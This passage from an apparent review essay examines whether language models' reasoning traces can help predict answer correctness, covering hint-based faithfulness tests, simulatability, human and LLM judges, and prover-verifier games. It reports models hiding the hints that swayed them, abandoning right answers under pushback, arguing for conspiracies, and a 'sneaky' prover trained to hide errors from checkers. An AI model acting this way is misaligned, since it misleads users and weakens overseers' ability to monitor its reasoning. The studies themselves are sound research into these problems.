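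Many of these false alarms come from the unusual arithmetic. In 353 of the 750 traces, a step used the wrong quantity, but either that quantity happened to have the right value or a later multiplication by zero erased the error. The marsh problem has 21 manatees per marsh and 21 salivary glands per manatee, so adding the wrong one leaves the total unchanged. Such coincidences should be rarer when quantities can take more than 23 values. In another 352 cases, the program could not parse the trace.

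Of the 750 traces, 384 passed every check of format, naming and arithmetic, and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. Overlooking these faults would not make a calibrator's predictions worse, because the answers were right. But the calibrator would presumably overlook the same kind of fault in traces with wrong answers, and the paper does not count those.

A trace's validity can also fail to indicate whether the answer is correct. Puduppully and colleagues trained other models on traces taken from unrelated problems. They answered 82% of problems of familiar difficulty correctly, although every trace they wrote belonged to some other problem. This is weak evidence that such traces help, because a model trained to write only the answer got 88%. Most of the problems were also short. On problems with 15 operations, the models trained on unrelated traces got about 20% right,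 while always answering 0 would have got about 15%.

Scrambled traces are better evidence that a model can use text no reader can follow. A model trained on traces with the first 30% of their sentences scrambled into a jumble of symbols got 75% of the 15-operation problems right, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no trace.

The models trained on swapped or scrambled traces never wrote a valid trace, so the AUROC of validity would be exactly 0.5 for them. A fixed rule that rejects answers with invalid traces would reject all their answers, while a calibrator trained on labelled answers from the same model would learn to ignore validity. This is a reason to fit a calibrator to each model, even when the cue seems obvious.

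### Errors that leave no mark in the trace

For ordinary questions, a calibrator has no list of the quantities each step should use. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, measured how well errors within a trace reveal a wrong answer without such a list. The main model was LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which is weak by current standards and solved 27.8% of 1,319 GSM8K problems.

Hegde's detector combined word statistics with four checks: whether the equations were true, whether the trace used the numbers in the question, whether the trace computed the requested quantity, and whether each step used only numbers from the question or earlier steps. After training on labelled traces, the detector had an AUROC of 0.741.

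The main obstacle was that 67.1% of the wrong traces contained no false equation. Checking equations alone therefore could not exceed an AUROC of 0.66, even if no right trace contained a false equation. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the remaining 41 to get $82. Every equation is true and each step follows from the last, but the first multiplication makes no sense for this question.

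The detector flagged traces like this, in which the model correctly carried out a wrong plan, less often than traces that reached right answers (12% versus 18.3%).

In the manatee problems, by contrast, 94% of the wrong answers at the hardest level had invalid traces. The results probably differ mainly because Puduppully and colleagues' program could compare each trace with the correct plan, while Hegde's detector could compare it only with the numbers in the question. A calibrator that relies on soundness therefore has to understand the question well enough to judge the trace's plan.

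### Changing one quantity in the question

Hegde's second test can detect a wrong plan without needing the right one. A program turns the trace into a formula, changes one number in the question and computes the formula's new answer. It then asks the model the changed question once and compares the two answers. When the program changed the price of eggs from $2 to $5, the formula from the Janet trace gave $205 but the model answered $450, so the trace failed the test.

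The test gave usable results for 847 of the problems. The answer was right in 60.6% of traces that passed and 20.1% of traces that failed, compared with 31.6% overall. The test also failed 81.4% of traces with a wrong plan or a misread question, the kinds of error that the detector missed.

But failing the test is weak evidence of an error, because 45.5% of traces with right answers failed too. The model got only 28.6% of the changed questions right, so its answers often disagreed with its own correct method. A stronger model should cause fewer false alarms. However, a model that makes the same mistake on both versions passes the test, and a stronger model may repeat a larger share of its mistakes.

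The pass-or-fail result alone gives an AUROC of about 0.69. Combining it with the detector raised AUROC on these problems from 0.740 to 0.773, though Hegde first examined the weighting on the test set. The combination also requires an extra response from the main model for every question.

Finding errors did not lead to many corrections. Suppose a detector flags N answers, a fraction π of which are wrong, and the system replaces each with a second attempt. If second attempts repair a fraction R of the wrong answers and spoil a fraction D of the right ones, the number of right answers changes by

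N(πR − (1 − π)D)

The net gain is positive only if π is greater than D/(R + D). The detector flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong (π = 87.6%). Second attempts repaired 58 of the wrong answers (R = 12.3%) and spoiled 50 of the 67 right ones (D = 74.6%), so π had to exceed 85.9%, and the net gain was eight answers. Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector with the same number of retries would have gained only 66 answers, or 5 percentage points of accuracy.

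The low repair rate may be specific to a weak model, but the condition applies to any calibrator that triggers a retry. It doesn't apply to selective answering, where the system withholds flagged answers.

### Planting a hint

Checking an explanation's steps cannot show whether they led the model to its answer. In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers ask the model a question, ask it again with a hint such as a professor's supposed opinion, and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint presumably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

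Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), on models that are now obsolete. According to the essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they compared similar cases that differed in a biasing feature, which affected the answers but never appeared in the explanations.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) gives their main results in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When reinforcement learning made models use hints more, the models mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

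Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. How often a model mentioned the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. A keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses, so a calibrator that receives only the final response would miss most of the mentions.

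These rates depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search gave a rate of 74.4%, keywords combined with a panel of language models gave 82.6%, and a stricter judge, which required the hint to play a real part in the reasoning, gave 69.7%. For one model, the rates differed by 30.6 percentage points. The gap between 39% in one study and 89.9% in another may therefore come partly from how each study judged mentions.

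For a calibrator, it matters more which hints a model mentions than how many. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. By the usual standard, its traces were unfaithful when a hint helped. But a mention would still have been a useful warning, because the hint mentioned was nearly always harmful.

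### What a missing mention shows

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be accurate about the rest, since any short text has to omit some of what influenced the answer. On their view, the hint test measures whether an explanation mentions a known influence, and one that doesn't may simply be incomplete.

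The study first reproduced the usual result. When a hint led three small models to switch their answers, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention the hint. The study then replaced each of these explanations with three dots. If the answer changed, the explanation had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. A second test trained the model to unlearn individual reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable explanations contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

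Their best evidence comes from separating a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the explanation. To measure the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the explanation the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they left out the hint but inserted the explanation the model had written with it.

Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 0.10 with no hint and the original explanation. If adding only the hint raises it to 0.30, and substituting only the new explanation raises it to 0.45, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.35. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the explanations did not mention the hint. The explanations therefore influenced the models' answers rather than just being added afterward. A calibrator could look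 for errors in an explanation's argument for the hinted option, whether or not it named the professor.

Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They sampled many explanations per question and measured how often at least one of k explanations mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, this rate reached about 90% at k = 16, and they take the rise as a sign that single explanations are incomplete. But the measure can only rise with k. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 10% of its explanations would reach 81% at k = 16. They point out that hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares showed almost no rise in the small models, but a very low rate of random mention would produce the same result. A calibrator usually reads one explanation, so the rate for a single explanation is the relevant one.

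The language model they used to detect mentions was also inaccurate, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They repeated the first two tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

Another objection, from the 2026 position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, is that a single run is not conclusive evidence of faithfulness or its absence, because the same model can give different answers and explanations to the same question. Some changes of answer in a hint test may be ordinary variation, in which case the hint had no influence for the explanation to report.

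METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, accepts in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that developers can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value. It tested whether the text still contains enough information to monitor models in practice, and the results suggested that it might. METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for memory and planning, not an account of its thinking. A calibrator can use the scratchpad as a monitor would, since it needs only signs of error and not a complete record.

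### Cutting the reasoning short

The other main intervention changes the reasoning but not the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues introduced several versions, which truncated, paraphrased or inserted mistakes into the reasoning of Claude models. They found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, they also found that a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its reasoning more than both smaller and larger models did.

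Size is hard to interpret, because a model that can solve a problem without reasoning will give the same answer when its reasoning is removed. Low dependence on reasoning may therefore be a sign of ability, so a calibrator shouldn't treat it as a sign of error.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether the model depends on its reasoning and, separately, whether a reader can use it. For the first, they stopped the trace after each token k and recorded the probability p(k) that the model then gave to its eventual answer. With T tokens in the full trace, causal importance is

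(1/T) × the sum over k of JS(p(k), p(T))

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer has a probability of 0.90 from the start, the score is 0. If the probability is 0.25 for the first half of the trace and 0.90 for the second, the score is 0.17, using base-2 logarithms.

Their second measure, sufficiency, uses another language model as the reader. They deleted the answer from each trace and asked the reader to supply it twice, once with the question and once without. Sufficiency is the share of traces for which the reader gave the same answer both times.

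They then trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer without reasoning was 5 points more accurate on average than the model that reasoned. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. The training seems to have left both measures low mainly on tasks where the model didn't need to reason.

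Two changes to the training raised causal importance and sufficiency. On eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues trained the model on 64 reasoning traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. With this step, causal importance after reinforcement learning was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding either measure to the reward also raised both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same.

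Sufficiency matters more to a calibrator than causal importance. The scrambled manatee traces probably had high causal importance, because the model did far better with them than without any trace, but a reader could understand little of the scrambled part. High sufficiency does not make an explanation predictive either, because the test requires only that the reader's two answers agree. A trace that leads clearly to a wrong answer therefore passes. Yu and colleagues did not test whether their changes made it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones.

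### Predicting answers to altered questions

A faithful explanation should also help an observer predict what the model will do next. If the explanation for a diagnosis is that the patient's age decided it, an observer can guess the model's diagnosis for a similar but younger patient. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the usual test, which has two phases. In the first, a predictor, usually another language model, receives the original question, the model's answer and an altered question, and guesses the model's answer to the altered question. In the second, it also receives the explanation and guesses again.

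Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most questions asked for a yes-or-no judgment about a person described in a dataset, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The altered question described a real case that differed in at most two features. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

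(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% would score 10/30, or 33%. The models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%, which meant accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. The average score was 42.8% on diabetes questions and 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men rather than swerve it into four women, and explained that it avoided taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men. Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model.

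Any sensible argument for the answer might help, so the gain does not prove that the explanations describe the model's own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across five families, the substitutes kept 88% to 95% of the gain. Each family's own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so they probably contain some information that models from other families lack.

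Results from other tests vary. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both people and language models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that ordinary explanations from two Qwen models did not improve predictions across five predictors of different strengths. After further training, the models' explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The tasks may account for the difference from Mayne and colleagues' results.

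How much an explanation helps also depends on its type and on the task. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites one study in which chains of thought helped predictors substantially more than a model's own list of important input features, and another in which explanations helped more on skill tasks than on knowledge tasks. The paper also warns that a language model acting as predictor can bypass the explanation. A calibrator that can answer the question itself has the same problem.

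In all these studies, the task is to predict what the model will answer, but a calibrator has to predict whether an answer is right. Mayne and colleagues made a first attempt to connect the two and found that explanations helped predictors more when the model stated higher confidence. This result links faithfulness to stated confidence, which for many models is only weakly related to accuracy.

### Predicting correctness with and without faithfulness

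A calibrator only needs explanations to differ, on average, between right and wrong answers. Unfaithful explanations can meet this condition. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without offering new evidence. In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C, that tonsillar tissue is commonly found between two folds at the back of the mouth. After the challenge "Are you sure?", its reasoning trace again arrived at C, but its reply gave D.

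The trace can't be a faithful account of how the model arrived at D. It is still useful to a calibrator, which could detect that the trace's conclusion differs from the answer and lower the confidence in D. This check requires no knowledge of anatomy.

Such conflicts were common among the answers that Qwen3-32B abandoned. The table gives the results for 700 general-knowledge questions, with the model's reasoning mode on and off. The last two rows are the products of the first two.

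| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer changed to a wrong one | 12.0% | 30.1% |
| Share of these in which the reasoning still reached the right answer | 50.7% | 12.8% |
| Answer wrong, reasoning right | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Answer wrong, reasoning not right | 5.9% | 26.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the separate reasoning creates the conflict. The bottom rows show that the separate reasoning also prevented most of the cases in which answer and reasoning failed together, so the conflicts make up a larger share of fewer errors. The 50.7% comes from only 67 changed answers. The figure was 50.0% of 40 on a second multiple-choice dataset. It was lower on GSM8K, at 32% of 25, probably because the answer there is the last step of the calculation. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern as Qwen on even fewer cases.

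Conflicts between the model's trace and its answer were easier to find than to fix. When Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match the trace, the change did harm in 56% of cases on the general-knowledge questions and corrected an error in 13%. They suggest that the trace by then also contained the user's wrong option, and they call the trace a reliable detector but a poor guide to the right answer. The harm could also mean that the original answer was often right when it conflicted with the trace, which would make a conflict a weaker warning of error. A calibrator trained on labelled conflicts would learn how much weight to give them.

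A faithful explanation can also fail to predict correctness. In Hegde's experiment, 95 wrong traces passed the test in which one quantity changed, including 40 of the 180 with a wrong plan. In those 40 cases, the model seems to have followed the method it described, but the method was wrong. A calibrator that can check the arithmetic but not the plan would find nothing wrong with such a trace.

A faithful explanation can be useless to a calibrator. Suppose a model always picks the first of four options and always explains that it picked that option because it was first. The explanation is completely faithful, and an observer could use it to predict every later answer. But it is the same whether the first option is right or wrong, so even a perfect reader could not use it to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

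## People and untrained models as judges of explanations

A calibrator learns from labelled answers which features of an explanation accompany errors. People who read a model's explanations rarely have such labels, and neither does a language model that is simply asked whether an answer is right. Both must judge from what they already know and how convincing the explanation seems.

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

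Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 adults in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its probabilities, and few of them knew the subjects well. On the multiple-choice questions where they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

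When 122 of the participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, depending on the model. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions.

The other 179 participants read answers that varied in wording ("I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and in length. Long explanations made them more confident than short ones did, and a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" made them least confident. But the average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, so the explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Both scores are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence.

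Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's probability. Calibration and ranking were better in these ratings than with ordinary explanations. The improvement came from the probability, which a calibrator can use directly, rather than the reasons. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate.

### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

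Three other studies recorded whether people accepted an answer. A reader who becomes more trusting accepts more right answers and more wrong ones, so the useful measure is the gap between the acceptance rates for each. The gap is 100 percentage points for a perfect judge and about 0 for someone who guesses. A gap of 20 points corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60.

In the earliest study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers, 16 for each format, decided whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to fool readers. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, judged 78% of them correctly. Here "accepting" ChatGPT's answer means reaching the same verdict, since some groups did not see its answer.

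In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Each format had 25 participants, who earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgment.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 adults answered factual questions with the help of a fictional assistant. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

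| Task | What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 |
| Checking claims | Explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 |
| Checking claims | Arguments for both sides | 73% | 44% | 29 |
| Checking claims | Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Checking claims | Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 30 |
| Exam problems | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
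| Exam problems | Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Exam problems | Arguments for both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Exam problems | Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Exam problems | Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Factual questions | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Factual questions | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Factual questions | Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
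| Factual questions | Links and explanation | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

In all three studies, an explanation in favour of the answer made people accept more wrong answers. The effect was largest when people checked claims. Those who read a wrong explanation reached the right verdict 35% of the time, compared with 49% for those who saw only the claim. Overall, people who read explanations were right 74% of the time, less often than ChatGPT itself.

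In all three studies, however, the explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones, widening the gap by 12, 10 and 6 points. The standard errors of these increases are about 9, 10 and 5 points, so none is convincing alone, but all three are positive. Untrained readers probably get a little information from explanations.

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning traces are persuasive but not informative. With the full trace, acceptance of right answers rose from 60% to 75% while acceptance of wrong ones stayed at 54%. The gap between these two rates was as wide as with the two-sided arguments they recommend. Their conclusion fits the one-sided explanations better. However, the study is too small to rank the formats, with only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers for each.

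Participants relied far too much on their impressions of a trace when judging answers. They accepted 87% of the answers whose trace they found helpful and 36% of the others. But the published rates imply that 45% of the first group and 56% of the second were wrong.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports that explanations made 20 volunteers 29% more accurate and 25% more confident when evaluating trust. Accuracy and confidence would also rise if the volunteers simply copied a model that was usually right.

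### Formats that help people find errors

Contradictions in an explanation can help people reject a wrong answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions may explain part of this gap. Si and colleagues examined why people had rejected wrong explanations, and the most common reason was also a contradiction, in 41% of cases.

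Giving people a text to check the answer against helped more than giving them an explanation. In both studies that provided such a text, the gap was widest with the text alone, and adding an explanation did not widen it. In the experiment with factual questions, links to sources widened the gap by 16 points, about three standard errors, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. People took longer with the Wikipedia passages, at 2.5 minutes per claim, than with ChatGPT's explanation, at 1.0 minute.

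Two studies tried arguments for both sides, and in each the gap was wider than with one-sided explanations. People who checked claims mostly compared how strong the two arguments were, or noticed that both reached the same verdict. The method fails when the model invents evidence for the wrong side. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated that rank and its argument against gave the correct one, fifth, so readers had to guess. Two-sided arguments also made people reject more right answers.

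The layout of an explanation matters too. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates check solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one format. Nine of the ten had a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Students judged 81% to 86% of the solutions correctly with three interactive formats and 74% with plain text.

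Finding the faulty step is a better measure, because it requires more than a general suspicion:

| Format | Faulty step found |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 66.1% |
| One highlighted step at a time | 79.3% |
| Lines of simple code with a list of variables | 80.1% |
| Diagram linking the quantities | 85.2% |

The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and response time, so at least two must be misprints. In its separate comparisons, every interactive format still did better than plain text for locating the error. These comparisons are the best evidence here that a well-presented explanation helps people locate errors. It is less clear how much the explanation helps them judge the answer, because no group saw the answer alone and undergraduates can solve such problems themselves.

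### Language models as untrained judges

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked language models whether answers were right, with and without the reasoning trace. The judges had no training for the task and had to reply "certain" or "uncertain" immediately. For factual questions answered by two models, the next table gives the judges' acceptance rate for right answers minus their rate for wrong answers, calculated from the published rates.

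| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers: answer only | With trace | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers: answer only | With trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | 10 | 51 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 54 | 77 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 46 | 52 | 61 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 48 | 80 | 15 |

Seeing the trace narrowed the gap in seven of the eight cases. DeepSeek-V3.1's traces misled every judge, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. GPT-4o accepted 17% of that model's wrong answers without the trace and 87% with it.

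Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use the reasoning as evidence. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy at judging Qwen3-8B's answers rose from 76% to 84% when it saw the reasoning trace. But 77% of those answers were wrong, so a judge could gain accuracy just by rejecting more answers. With the trace, the share of wrong answers that Sonnet accepted fell from 29% to 8%, and the share of right answers it accepted fell from 91% to 56%.

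A set of competition mathematics answers avoids this problem because half of them were right. Five of the six judges became less accurate when they saw the trace. GPT-4o fell from 96% to 90% and Qwen3-14B from 80% to 56%. Only Llama-3.1-8B improved, from 53% to 64%.

In contrast, the trained readers of Xiao and colleagues improved when they received the full response. Training on labelled answers probably accounts for much of the difference, since it can teach a reader that a fluent trace is weak evidence of a correct answer. The yes-or-no verdicts may also exaggerate the harm, because a judge that accepts 98% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones may still be more confident in the right ones. A calibrator could use the judge's probabilities to detect that difference.

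Irrelevant material also affected the judges' decisions. Tu and colleagues added four true but unrelated facts, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, to the start of each trace. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%, although the answers were the same. When the facts were at the end of the trace, GPT-4o's rate fell only to 39%.

Judges may do better if they reason before deciding. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that writing an explanation before the verdict generally made judges more consistent, especially weaker ones on hard comparisons, though a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake.

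### Judging one's own answers

A model that judges its own answer also tends to be more confident in it than if the same answer came from the user. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. They did this with all four options of each MMLU question and asked for the model's confidence in each. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

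| Way of asking | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The model had not chosen most of these options, and they came with no explanations. The difference therefore comes from how the conversation presents the answer, not from any information the model has about how it reached that answer. The percentage version also changed "your answer" to "the answer" in the question, which may have contributed.

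Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. For the open-weight models, this lowered calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on how they asked. But three of every four options were wrong, so almost anything that made the models less confident would have lowered the error. Confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's, when it should add up to 100%. The study measured calibration error and Brier score but not ranking, so it doesn't show that the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

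Other researchers have studied self-preference, a judge's tendency to choose its own answer over another model's. Because the judge's own answer may be better, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the judge's scores with reference judgments of quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that judges wrongly preferred their own answers mainly on problems they had trouble solving.

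Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suggest a simpler cause. A judge that can't solve a problem may vote almost at random, and some of those votes will go to its own wrong answer. They tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with a similarly inferior one from another model. On one set of open-ended requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave an average probability of 39% to its own inferior answers and about 32% to the replacements, so about 7 points depended on who wrote them. In four earlier experiments that they repeated, the judges' uncertainty explained about 90% of the apparent self-preference.

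*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this after controlling for uncertainty.

### Explanations written to persuade or to be checked

A model needs no special training to argue convincingly for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed people's beliefs substantially, and neither was consistently more persuasive. Participants rated the model as more informative when it argued for the conspiracy. However, arguments against the theory produced more of the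 largest changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments.

Training can make explanations more persuasive still. In Wang's experiments, when models were rewarded for convincing a fixed judge, the judge's acceptance rate rose much faster than the models' accuracy. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changed both the reward and the judge. It used two models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family and school arithmetic problems with known answers. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions that had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. Any solution that fitted the role received a higher reward than any that didn't, and among those that fitted, more convincing solutions received higher rewards.

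The smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct. In every round, the researchers first trained it on labelled solutions from earlier provers and then trained the prover against it. The aim was a verifier with two properties:

- **Completeness**, which means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness**, which means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same type can write.

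Kirchner and colleagues prove that, if the prover can write anything, these properties hold exactly when the game reaches an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. Real language models can only approximate these two conditions. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), which introduced the game, had shown that letting the prover commit first leads to bad outcomes.

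Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover more accurate. People who checked the solutions in limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. So explanations that were easier for a small model to check were also easier for people to check, and the errors that the sneaky prover learned to hide from the small model were harder for people to find. The verifier could learn from each new batch of sneaky solutions, but people who meet such solutions in ordinary use would have no labelled examples to learn from.

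The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax, but people found its solutions easier to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* uses a separate model to write up the solutions, so the solver stays unchanged and keeps its accuracy. The paper calls the rewritten solutions clearer but leaves measuring the improvement with human readers to future work. It also suggests that part of the original tax may have arisen because the prover could not reason before writing its solution.
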